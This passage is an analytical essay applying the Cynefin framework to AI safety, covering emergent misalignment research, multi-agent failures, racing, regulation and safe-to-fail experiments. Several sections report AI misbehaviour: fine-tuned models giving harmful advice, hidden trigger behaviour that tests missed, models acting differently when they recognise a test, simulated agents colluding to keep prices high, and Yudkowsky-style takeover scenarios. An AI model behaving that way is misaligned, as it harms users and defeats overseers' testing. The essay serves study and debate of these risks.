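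Emergent misalignment is one of the better cases. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025), from OpenAI, identified a feature that was active in misaligned models and corresponds to the voices of morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the feature made a model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. The feature's strength comes close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, a single quantity that summarizes a great deal of detail.

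Wang and colleagues explained behaviour that others had already discovered, but if AI models are complicated rather than complex, it should also be possible to predict their behaviour. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic represented traits such as malice, flattery and the tendency to invent facts as directions in a network's internal activity. They used these directions to estimate how much a dataset would push a model towards each trait before fine-tuning the model on it. The estimates agreed well with the changes they measured after fine-tuning. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and traits they had named in advance, so it is too early to say how well the method would work for a frontier model or a trait that nobody has thought of.

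Other researchers have lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that a popular technique for finding features did worse than a much simpler one at detecting harmful requests. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and his colleagues on the team described shifting from trying to reverse-engineer networks almost in full to building partial tools that they can test on practical problems.

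A frozen model therefore belongs in the complicated domain, though much of it is still beyond anyone's ability to analyse. For now, developers mostly probe it instead, in line with Snowden's rule for when analysis is slow. The behaviour that a new round of training will produce is better treated as complex, with parts of it moving to the complicated domain as researchers learn to forecast them.

### Proof, trial or myth

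Researchers who want to align such models disagree about how much anyone can know beforehand. The most demanding position is that developers should prove a system safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that world model.

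For an insulin pump, the world model might be equations for how blood sugar responds to each dose, and the specification might be that blood sugar never drops to a dangerous level. The verifier can check each dose and block any that it can't prove safe, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to understand how the network inside the pump works, which is the problem interpretability tries to solve. But the proof depends on the world model being accurate. If there is a 5% chance that the equations leave out something important, such as a drug that the patient takes without telling anyone, a flawless proof still leaves up to a 5% chance of harm. And nobody has equations for the effects of a general assistant that advises nurses, which depend on how the nurses interpret its advice.

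Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) defends a more empirical approach. The company thinks nobody yet knows whether alignment will be fairly easy, very hard or practically impossible, so it spreads its research over these possibilities and learns from experiments on real models. Experiments can reveal things that would be hard to work out by reasoning alone, such as the finding that permission to cheat prevents wider misalignment. But a remedy found by trial on one model may not work on its successor, and the trigger-phrase experiment shows that a test can miss the problem entirely. The approach also only works if developers can survive their failures.

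These approaches are compatible. A hospital could put a verifier in front of the insulin pump and rely on experiments and monitoring for the assistant. In Cynefin's terms, proof suits the parts of the problem that people can isolate and describe, and iteration suits the rest.

Untangled's *“AI Alignment” isn't a problem — it's a myth* uses Snowden's framework to reject the goal of alignment itself. Its writer worked for eight years in the US government and led a digital centre at USAID, the foreign aid agency. A planning tool used there, the logical framework, set out how each project's inputs would lead to outputs and the outputs to its purpose, as though the world were ordered. The newsletter argues that alignment researchers make the same mistake.

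It begins from the claim that many of the systems AI will act in are unordered. That is plausible, and anyone who accepts Cynefin will grant it, but it doesn't cover all of those systems.

The next step in the argument is that cause and effect "just doesn't apply" in unordered systems. Snowden doesn't go this far, since his probes would be pointless if actions had no effects. *Untangled* also relies on actions having effects when it recommends experiments through which "possible solutions start to reveal themselves".

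The argument then fails because it treats alignment as a matter of producing chosen outcomes in the world, which was the aim of the logical framework. Alignment concerns the system's own aims and behaviour, and a system can have suitable aims in surroundings that nobody can predict. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast because it responds to temperature changes as they happen. Hospitals train nurses to be honest and careful without knowing which patients will arrive. Sometimes a careful nurse has a bad outcome, but that doesn't show that training her was futile.

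So unpredictable surroundings don't show that alignment is a myth. That claim also conflicts with the newsletter's own advice to experiment towards a solution, which would be pointless if no solution could exist. Unpredictability does support the weaker conclusion that experts can't solve alignment once, in advance, and then leave it alone. Untangled also repeats a good point from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, that the labels in training data encode the values of whoever did the labelling, so the intentions a model learns to match can be those of a few people. The evidence that aims are hard to shape comes from inside the models, where training on bad code produced answers about enslaving humans, and it would be just as worrying in a perfectly orderly world.

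### Snowden's view of AI

Snowden doesn't accept that these systems are intelligent, and in an undated post for the Cynefin Company he refuses to use the term "artificial intelligence". He describes AI as inductive almost by definition, meaning that it generalises from examples. People, in his view, evolved to a large degree for abduction, which means guessing at what would explain a surprise. He reprints an illustration with beans. Someone who takes white beans from a bag and concludes that all the beans in it are white is using induction. Someone who knows that all the beans in the bag are white, finds some white beans, and concludes that they came from the bag is using abduction. The second conclusion could easily be wrong, and Snowden admits that the same habit makes people prone to conspiracy theories. He says that abduction without training data had not yet been possible for algorithms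 and might never be. He drew the same contrast between AI and people in his slides of January 2026.

In HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, Snowden argues that a model trained on whatever people could scrape from the web will reinforce past prejudices and miss anything new, so users should design the training data themselves. He sees a greater danger to the users, who lose the capacity for judgement, especially moral judgement, when they let AI exercise it for them. He says there is strong evidence for this, but the article doesn't cite any. Krakauer also worries about cognitive atrophy, which he considers a greater threat from AI than existential risk. The company's newsletter *Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable* (2026) takes a similar view and divides work between people and machines by domain. It says machines dominate in the clear domain and support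 experts in the complicated one. In the complex domain, they can help to detect patterns after people have run experiments, but they "cannot create meaning". The newsletter doesn't say which domain a model itself belongs in.

Floridi et al. (2025) argue that the output of language models only looks like abduction, but the risk doesn't depend on whether they are right. The results on emergent misalignment fit the form of an abductive inference fairly well: people who mean harm hide security holes in code, this code has hidden security holes, so its author means harm. Whether the network reasoned this way or only extended a statistical pattern, it went on to give harmful advice on other subjects. A model can therefore carry a bad pattern into unexpected areas even if it doesn't understand the pattern.

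Snowden's advice to design the training data is sensible, and the experiments confirm that the data matters a great deal. But Betley and colleagues designed their data and knew exactly what was in it, and they still had to train the model to find out what it would learn.

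## Which other parts of AI safety are ordered, complex or chaotic?

Much AI safety work has little to do with what a model has learned. It includes deciding who may log in to the machines that hold the model, working out how much computing went into it, and responding when it does damage. Kurtz and Snowden's placement exercise suits such a mixed collection because participants place concrete items and split the ones they can't agree on.

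The table places ten such tasks, but only one placement comes from a source. The software architect Chris Richardson (2026), in *Why GenAI-based coding agents are a complex domain in Cynefin*, puts the use of coding agents, AI systems that write and change software, in the complex domain. The other nine placements are marked "own" because no source makes them, and a group with different experience might reasonably move them. To make each placement testable, the last column gives a result that would count against it.

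| Task | Placement | Reason | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine access control | Clear (own) | Established practice applies: people get the access their job needs and lose it when they leave | Old accounts stay open although staff follow the procedure |
| Incident reporting | Clear for the form, complex for what people report (own) | Staff decide what to report partly by watching what happened to the last person who did | Reports closely match an independent count of incidents |
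| Protection of model weights | Complicated, with a complex edge (own) | Experts can find most weaknesses, but attackers change their methods in response | Expert teams inspecting the same system keep finding different weaknesses |
| Measurement of training compute | Complicated, close to clear (own) | The total follows from the hardware and the hours | Auditors with the same records reach very different totals |
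| Capability evaluation | Complicated for the score, complex for the forecast (own) | Testers can repeat a test, but users and other systems shape what happens after release | Forecasts made before release keep coming true |
| Adoption of coding agents | Complex (Richardson) | Small changes in wording or model version can change the result a great deal | One team's practice works unchanged for other teams and the next model |
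| Interaction among many AI agents | Complex (own) | Groups produce patterns that tests of single agents miss | Tests of single agents predict what the group does |
| Racing between developers | Complex (own) | Each developer reacts to its rivals and to the rules | Developers respond to new rules as analysts forecast |
| Public and political reaction | Complex (own) | People react to each other's reactions | Surveys taken before an event predict the response to it |
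| Response to a live incident | Chaotic, or clear if a rehearsed plan fits (own) | Harm continues while people work out what is happening | Responders can name the cause at once |

### Counts and what they mean

Training compute is about as ordered as anything in AI. It is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. An auditor with the right records can find it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the fraction of that speed they reached, and the running time in seconds. For 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of full speed for 90 days, this gives

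10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵.

Legislators like to use training compute because two auditors can agree on the amount. The European Union's AI Act is among the laws that use it to distinguish the makers of general-purpose models from the firms that adapt them, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) note in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. But compute is an input, and *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that inputs don't describe capability by themselves. For example, a model with 70 billion weights beat one four times its size that had used about the same amount of compute. A legislator who treats compute as a measure of danger can therefore be wrong even when the auditor's total is exact.

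Incident reports have the same weakness. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose operators report crashes and disengagements (when the car stops driving itself). Even accurate counts may not show how safely the cars drive unless somebody has established how these events relate to safety. Suppose a hospital ward has 100 near misses a month and staff report 10% of them. A year later it has 80 and staff report half. Reports have risen from 10 to 40 although the ward has become safer. Similarly, if an AI company's staff report more incidents every month, the company may be getting worse at preventing incidents, or staff may be reporting a larger share of them. It could find out which by searching a random sample of its logs.

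Even the clear tasks depend on people following the procedures. If approval to use a server takes three days, engineers will start sharing a password, and the access procedure will no longer match what they do. Protecting the weights is harder because nobody can take back a stolen copy. Security specialists can still analyse most of the ways an attacker could get in, so this task needs fail-safe design far more than probes.

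### What does a test score forecast?

The group at the wall would have to split the "Capability evaluation" note. Giving a model a fixed set of problems and marking the answers is complicated work, though it takes more care than it seems to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance depends heavily on the examples and the prompt that the testers choose, which makes it difficult to prove that a system can't do something dangerous. A system that fails a test may succeed when someone else writes a better prompt.

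Forecasting what the model will do after release is a different kind of task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can do something says little about when it will try, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its surroundings will let any harm follow. The expected number of harmful events is roughly

*N* × *a* × *s* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of tasks people give the model, *a* the share in which it attempts something harmful, *s* the share of attempts that succeed, and *d* the share of successes that nobody stops in time.

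A capability test estimates only *s*. Suppose it comes out at 30%. The testers also watch the model do 1,000 ordinary tasks and see no harmful attempts. By a standard rule of thumb, they can then be 95% confident that *a* is below 3 in 1,000, and no more than that. If people use the model 10 million times and *d* is 1%, the expected number of harmful events lies anywhere between 0 and

10⁷ × 0.003 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 90.

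More testing would narrow the range, but only if the test tasks resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. The value of *d* is harder to estimate because it depends on what users, other software and attackers will do once they have the model, which is not yet determined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most assessments test a model in isolation and that few involve representative numbers of people.

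*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that these gaps do not show that a model has a hidden dangerous capability. They can also make a model look better than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent whose code worked but still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends deciding beforehand what a test is meant to measure, checking it against other tests, and treating monitoring after release as part of the measurement. A developer that follows this advice analyses the score and probes what the score doesn't capture. It could also publish its expected incident rates before each release. If those forecasts were consistently accurate, that would justify moving this part of evaluation to the complicated domain.

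### Adopting AI at work

Most people who apply Cynefin to AI are advising companies on how to use AI. In *GenAI application development* (July 2024), Richardson wrote that building applications on language models was "arguably" complex, since a prompt that works for one model might fail with another. In his 2026 article, he makes the same claim about coding agents without the "arguably". He considers ordinary developer tools, such as programming languages and databases, clear or complicated because they follow stable rules that people can learn.

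Richardson explains the difference partly by randomness, because a language model samples each word from a range of likely ones. This is the weaker part of his case, because random results can still be forecast if the odds stay the same. A casino can closely forecast its yearly revenue from roulette, and a manager could plan around an agent that fixed 70% of a certain type of bug every week. His better point is that an agent's odds change. The result depends on the prompt, the model version, the tools and the existing code, and several of these may change in the same month. He therefore advises the team that runs a company's development platform to provide guardrails, let other teams experiment, and share what those teams learn, rather than impose a single way of using agents.

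*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a team can move the work to the complicated domain. When somebody gives an agent a vague request, the model fills in the unusual cases from its training. A precise specification that a computer can check settles those cases beforehand. For example, the specification for a drug dose calculator might require the program to reject any dose above the maximum for the patient's weight. The team then knows whether the code follows that rule before any patient is involved, instead of finding out in hindsight.

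This works only as far as the specification goes. If nobody thought to include patients with failing kidneys in it, the code can pass every check and still harm one of them. Deciding what to build remains complex, which is also why Richardson thinks software development was complex before agents arrived. The two positions are quite compatible, because teams can specify what they understand and experiment with the rest.

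*Embrace complexity*, a practitioner's guide to adopting AI, favours experiment more strongly and recommends a portfolio of safe-to-fail trials. It describes squads that reported to leaders every month on how staff were using and misusing AI. It also says that managers whose adoption plan assumes a knowable future state are treating a complex problem as a complicated one. This is not true of every adoption plan. A hospital that replaces one dictation program with a better one can know fairly well what the result will look like, and a portfolio of experiments would waste its nurses' time.

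### What kind of system do many AI agents form?

Companies increasingly use AI agents that work with or against other AI agents. These interactions can go wrong even if each agent is safe by itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names three types of failure, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) defines. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two scheduling agents each leave the last free bed for the other to fill. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping goals compete harmfully, as when two hospitals' purchasing agents bid up the price of a scarce drug. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, as when suppliers' agents work together to keep prices high.

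In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report several such failures that occurred frequently. They built 15 simulated workplaces and markets and ran each condition repeatedly, changing only how the agents interacted. Agents selling goods drifted into keeping prices high, although nobody had told them to and they had no separate channel for making a deal. Agents competing for cheap computing time sometimes favoured each other and left the rest waiting. In group discussions, the majority could win even when the moderator had initially opposed it, and a cue that one agent had authority led others to drop plans that met the required standards.

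Kurtz and Snowden's three reasons why human groups are harder to simulate than ant colonies are useful questions to ask about AI agents.

People switch between identities, so an observer can't always tell whether to study the person or the group. The agents that Huang and colleagues studied seem simpler. Those with fixed roles mostly kept to them, even when their instructions were out of date, but some left their roles when shared rewards and penalties for idling gave them a reason to. Deciding what to study may even be harder with agents than with people, since 10,000 agents can run on one model and share its mistakes.

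People also change the rules they live by. The simulated sellers got round the aim of fair competition, and warning them against it often didn't stop them while it was still profitable. Agents were much worse at making rules. When a negotiation stalled, they couldn't break the deadlock without an arbitrator, and they tended to carry on with unclear instructions where a human team would have stopped to ask. Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on each agent are not enough and that designers must build rules into the environment, for example by auditing the market.

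Finally, people can respond to distant events because they have language, which ants lack. AI agents have language, so in principle they can do this too. Some evidence comes from Moltbook, a website modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote.

Two studies of Moltbook seem to disagree. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents over eight months. As in human communities, a few posts attracted huge discussions while most got little notice, and interest in a post faded at a similar rate. One difference from Reddit survived all their checks. Upvotes on Reddit grow roughly in proportion to comments, whereas on Moltbook they grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion ten times as long had about six times the upvotes.

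Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the same site in its first weeks and found hardly any sign that agents influenced one another. Agents ignored feedback, no lasting leaders emerged, and the community had no shared memory of its past. *The Moltbook Files* (2026), however, cites work in which agents shifted their content towards whatever had received upvotes.

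The findings can all be partly right. A crowd can have human-looking overall statistics even if its members barely listen to each other, because a feed that ranks popular posts first will concentrate attention whoever is reading. All of the evidence is also flawed. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, and according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an access key could post as any agent.

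A group of AI agents is therefore probably complex, though not much like a human community. Engineers can analyze it more thoroughly than a human community, because they can simulate it with the same models that a company plans to use and run a test market a hundred times, changing one rule at a time. But the test can't include agents that other companies haven't built yet, or the people who instruct them.

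### Racing responds to the other runner

Racing means developers cut back on safety because they fear a rival will get ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

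Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. This chance grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player in the 90% group who chose unsafe half the time faced a 45% chance.

The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had predicted safer play at the higher risk. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their rival's last move did. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe choice made the odds of choosing unsafe about 1.8 times as high, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this is weaker and depends on the other variables in the model. Fernández Domingos and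 Han had not planned these analyses in advance, so another experiment should test the results before anyone relies on them.

The way players respond to each other is enough to make a race hard to forecast. If two developers each copy the other's last move, they stay safe if both begin safely, stay unsafe if both begin unsafely, and swap places every round if only one begins safely. An analyst who knew this rule would still need to know the opening moves. Real developers don't follow a fixed rule, and they watch regulators as well as rivals. If they resemble the players, a law that reduces the leader's lead could make the leader less careful, whereas a law that slowed everyone equally might not. This is a guess based on a game in which risky choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas in AI much of the danger falls on other people.

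*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that most formal models assume a winner-takes-all race, but that AI development need not be one if institutions reward cooperation. Its examples include safety tests that laboratories develop together and a proposal to share extraordinary profits from AI widely. A small agreement of this kind would make a reasonable probe, since the parties can leave it.

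The rules also depend on public opinion, which can form before the facts are known. Screenshots from Moltbook led to international headlines about AI becoming conscious. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. No one could have predicted the headlines by studying what the agents actually did.

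### Are fixed risk categories a mistake?

Many AI laws sort systems into risk categories, such as low, high and unacceptable, and attach duties to each. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this approach treats a complex system as if it were ordered, because it assumes that officials can list the harms beforehand and that companies will comply without changing anything else. Paz writes that companies instead adapt, and the harm moves to areas the regulator isn't monitoring.

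He illustrates this with a rule against discrimination in automated hiring and lending. The regulator calls such systems high-risk and requires audits and human oversight. Companies respond by splitting each decision among a filter, a recommendation system and a human reviewer, and each piece falls below the high-risk threshold. The audits check the pieces separately, but the discrimination comes from how they combine. Smaller firms can't afford the paperwork and leave the market. Applicants are no better off, even though all the documents are in order.

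Paz wants regulators to treat each rule as an intervention they may have to reverse, map who influences whom, try rules in simulations, and judge success by outcomes across the whole system. Much of this is sensible and close to probing. But his main evidence is a scenario he made up. He says the pattern has occurred repeatedly but cites no case of it. He also concedes that risk-based rules work reasonably well for simple or complicated systems and are useful "in limited contexts", which leaves open how much of AI regulation those contexts cover.

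Laufer and colleagues explain more exactly how a rule can backfire. In their model, a developer builds a general AI system, a specialist firm adapts it, and they share the revenue. To see the effect in the simplest version, suppose the revenue is twice the product's level of safety, the two companies split it equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
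|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9, duty on the specialist only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The weak rule lowers safety because the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever happens, so it stops contributing. This supports Paz's claim that companies adapt and that harm can follow. But the last row supports fixed standards, because when both companies have a binding minimum, each can count on the other, and the product becomes safer while both earn more than they did without any rule. A few lines of algebra are also enough to predict the adaptation, so a system in which people respond to rules need not be complex. Real companies have many rivals and more than one way to cut costs, so this example can't be used to prove anything about a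 particular law.

Fixed rules can also make a system more ordered. Kurtz and Snowden say that people can move a system from complexity to order and hold it there until it becomes predictable. For example, the law makes drivers keep to one side of the road, so they don't have to work out which side oncoming cars will use. Similarly, a hospital that wants to buy an AI system benefits from knowing which duties apply before it signs. If regulators can revise everything at any time, companies may wait or try to influence the next revision.

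The problem in the hiring example is fairly simple to fix. The law can apply the category to the decision, so that any process that ranks job applicants is high-risk however many parts it has. Regulators can then test the whole process by comparing who gets hired with who applied. This keeps the fixed category and follows Paz's best suggestion, which is to watch outcomes across the system.

*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which deals with finance, takes a harder line. It says that banks cannot govern complex AI systems with their traditional methods for managing model risk, and that such systems cannot be adequately observed or controlled. In fact, a bank can log everything its model receives and produces and can switch the model off, although neither would let it predict how customers will react. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) more usefully says that governments already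 have experience of complex systems in public health, ecosystems and cities, and that some of it will transfer to AI.

### The wrong rule for an uncertain situation

A live incident can be chaotic for a short time. If an AI agent in a hospital starts cancelling operations overnight, the staff on duty should cut off its access first and find out why afterwards. A rehearsed plan, with a known way to shut the agent off and a paper list of the next day's patients, keeps the incident mostly in the clear domain unless the shutdown fails or other systems turn out to depend on the agent.

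Cynefin's rule for chaotic situations is act-sense-respond. GovInsider's *Act, sense, respond*, part of a series by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, offers it to government leaders as general advice on AI. The article says that "in uncertain environments, the framework's advice is blunt: act, sense, respond", but Cynefin's advice for most uncertain situations is to probe first. It also lists "ordered" and "complicated" as separate domains, although complicated is one of Cynefin's two ordered domains.

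The article gives a sound example of a probe, a small trial that can be amplified or dampened. An agency that wants AI in its public services should start with a narrow tool, such as one that helps call-centre staff find information, instead of writing a two-year strategy. It should then measure accuracy, bias, privacy and what staff and citizens think, and decide whether to expand, change or drop the tool.

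The wrong label could still do damage. In the complex domain, Kurtz and Snowden advise people to "stand still" but pay attention, and to make the patterns visible before they commit. A minister who remembered only the headline might think the point was speed, put the tool in every call centre at once, and check the error rate afterwards.

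## Can experiments on advanced AI be safe to fail?

A minister who tries an AI tool in one call centre risks some confused callers and a bad headline, and if the trial fails she can withdraw the tool. Snowden's rules for probes suit a situation like this, in which managers can usually take for granted that somebody has the power to stop the probe and that it resembles the situation they care about. With advanced AI, neither is a safe assumption. Adding them to Snowden's rules gives five conditions for a safe-to-fail experiment on an AI system:

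1. The loss has a limit, and people can recover from the worst of it.
2. The people running the experiment can see what happened.
3. They have time to stop it before the harm becomes irreversible.
4. Somebody has both the authority and the practical means to stop it.
5. The experiment is enough like the real case to teach something about it.

The first three follow the Cynefin Company's principles closely, but the list as a whole and its use on AI are not Snowden's.

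Suppose that a hospital lets an AI agent order drugs for its pharmacy. The agent can spend only a fixed sum, and the pharmacists keep 14 days' stock of every essential drug, which limits the loss. They count the stock once a week, and an emergency delivery takes five days. The third condition then requires that

time to notice + time to correct < time until the harm is irreversible.

In the worst case this is 7 + 5 = 12 days, which is less than 14. If they counted once a month, the trial would no longer be safe to fail, even with the same agent. It would also fail the fourth condition if the only person who could suspend the agent's account was away for the weekend. A trial in July may not teach the hospital much about January, when flu is common.

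People can lose control of a system when just one condition fails. A commenter on *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a 2026 post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (ASI is artificial superintelligence), gives two examples from spaceflight. Engineers lost control of a Viking spacecraft at once when they lost their only way of sending it corrections. They lost Mars Observer slowly, as vapour built up for 11 months where no sensor could detect it. According to another commenter, the manuals at Chernobyl told operators to avoid the conditions in which the reactor later exploded, but the control system didn't display the number they needed to do this, which a computer in a separate building had to calculate. The commenters give no sources, so these examples are better treated as illustrations than as history.

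Slow feedback is a more ordinary problem. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) report that persuasive evidence of harm took some 25 years to accumulate for the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. They also point out that regulators could hardly monitor all of the more than 60,000 commercial chemicals, so a detectable effect may go unnoticed.

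### Why safer tests teach less

Developers can meet the first four conditions fairly easily by testing a weak model, or by testing a strong one on isolated computers. But a weak model may lack the abilities that would cause trouble, and tests on isolated computers can't show what a model would do with a bank account and a thousand trusting users. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

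In the pharmacy, the safest test uses a copy of the ordering system and invented patients. It will show whether the agent can count or places absurd orders, but not that the pharmacists stop checking its orders after three months without a mistake, or that a supplier finds a way to sell it drugs that are about to expire. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014) makes the general point that in some complex systems no controlled experiment can cover everything that might happen under real conditions.

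One compromise is to test a weak model with full access to the outside world and a strong model with hardly any, then combine the results. Suppose possible harm is proportional to the model's ability times its access, each measured from 0 to 1.

| | Access 0.1 | Access 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Ability 1 | 0.1 | not tested |

Raising either access or ability alone adds 0.09 to the harm. A tester who assumes that these effects add up will forecast 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.19 for the strong model with full access, but the formula gives 1, more than five times as much. A tester who assumed that ability and access multiply would get the right answer from the same three tests. So the value of safe tests depends on having a decent theory of how their results combine, and researchers have no accepted theory of this for advanced AI.

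Small steps help keep experiments safe to fail because each new system resembles the last one. They help less if harm jumps at a threshold, as in the model of a reef that looks healthy until the pressure on it passes a certain point.

### Errors that end the learning

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people cannot use trial and error to manage existential risks, which he defines as those where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. By his standard, Chernobyl, Bhopal and even the two world wars were endurable, and people have learned to handle such hazards partly by suffering them. After an existential disaster, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He therefore calls it unworkable to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from experience,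 which is close to what Cynefin calls probing. His list of possible disasters includes a badly programmed superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a computer to do it.

This argument is hard to fault where a failure would be existential. But developers can't use it to identify which experiments carry that risk, and most experiments on AI systems plainly don't.

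Taleb and colleagues make the argument with probabilities. They defend a narrow version of the precautionary principle, under which people who propose an action must show that it is safe if it might cause harm that spreads everywhere and can't be undone. For local harm they are happy with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They compare harm that can't be undone to a gambler's ruin. If each trial carries a chance *p* of ruin, and the trials are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

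*S* = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each trial has a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, even though each trial looks reasonable by itself. Taleb and colleagues use the example of a one in ten thousand risk, which gives the same 37% after 10,000 trials. If the trials continue forever, ruin is certain.

That last step depends on the risk staying roughly the same. If people learn from each trial, so that the risk starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its current value each time, the risks add up to only 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1 however many trials there are, and the chance of survival never drops below about 90%. If each trial instead uses a slightly more powerful system, so that the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by a thousandth of its current value each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is about 18%. Much of the disagreement about trial and error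 with AI is about whether people can learn to reduce the risk faster than more powerful systems increase it.

The sum also counts every trial as a separate gamble. Bostrom calls the first atomic test the first man-made existential risk because there was some concern at the time that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. This is now known to be physically impossible, but he argues that it still counted as a risk for anyone who couldn't rule it out. A hundred later tests of similar bombs did not multiply that risk by a hundred, because the first had shown that such a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Similarly, a million conversations with one AI model are not a million separate gambles on whether it has some fatal flaw, though the question arises again with a much more capable model.

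Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so that no benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, for example from a pandemic that a better AI system would have helped to stop, then both options have infinite expected harm and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Comparing the two probabilities would be more useful. Taleb and colleagues avoid total paralysis by treating some risks as practically zero, on the ground that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations every day for 3 billion years. That record is slightly less reassuring about nature than it seems, because we could not have observed one in which life died out, and no such record exists for advanced AI.

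### The first critical try

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of relying on trial and error for alignment. One commenter on his 2026 post called a try critical if the people making it will probably get no second chance. Launching an AI system that could overpower humanity would be a critical try, because a misaligned system could stop or kill the people who might have fixed it.

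In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says he would call none of alignment's difficulties impossible if people had 100 years and unlimited retries, as science usually does. But he argues that simple solutions tend to arrive late. For decades, for example, engineers built most neural networks with sigmoids, formulas that set how strongly an artificial neuron responds, before a simpler formula, the ReLU, caught on. He argues that developers will be using the equivalent of sigmoids throughout on the first critical try.

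When someone suggested that the difficulty of these problems was an empirical question, Yudkowsky (2016) replied that he was nervous about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems misbehaved, an optimist could say that more predictive power would fix it. That might be true, but Yudkowsky wasn't sure the world would last until systems had that power.

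Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book separates the time Before, when people can observe a failure and learn from it, from the time After, when a failure kills the observers. Yudkowsky and Soares picture AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Every rung brings five times as much money, nobody knows where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone.

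*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but not the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned. It adds that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single fatal threshold. A commenter replies that gradual progress doesn't remove the gap between Before and After, because people still have to generalise across it.

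Experience so far can't do much to settle this. A climber two rungs below the explosive one has had the same climb as someone on a harmless ladder. Better evidence would be less damaging AI failures that resemble the feared one and happen before it. Lawfare's review of the book calls its thesis unproven and lists three questions the book leaves open: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over.

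### What people lose by waiting for guarantees

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, attacked the demand for guarantees in a letter to *American Scientist* days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Wildavsky (1979) writes in *Trial Without Error* that there is no learning without error, and that people who must know the outcome before they act can't do anything new. The steam engine would never have met that requirement. The first models of anything are unreliable, and without them a second generation has nothing to learn from. He also thinks that proving the absence of harm is extremely expensive, because ruling out one hypothetical danger after another uses up resources that people may need for a danger they didn't think of.

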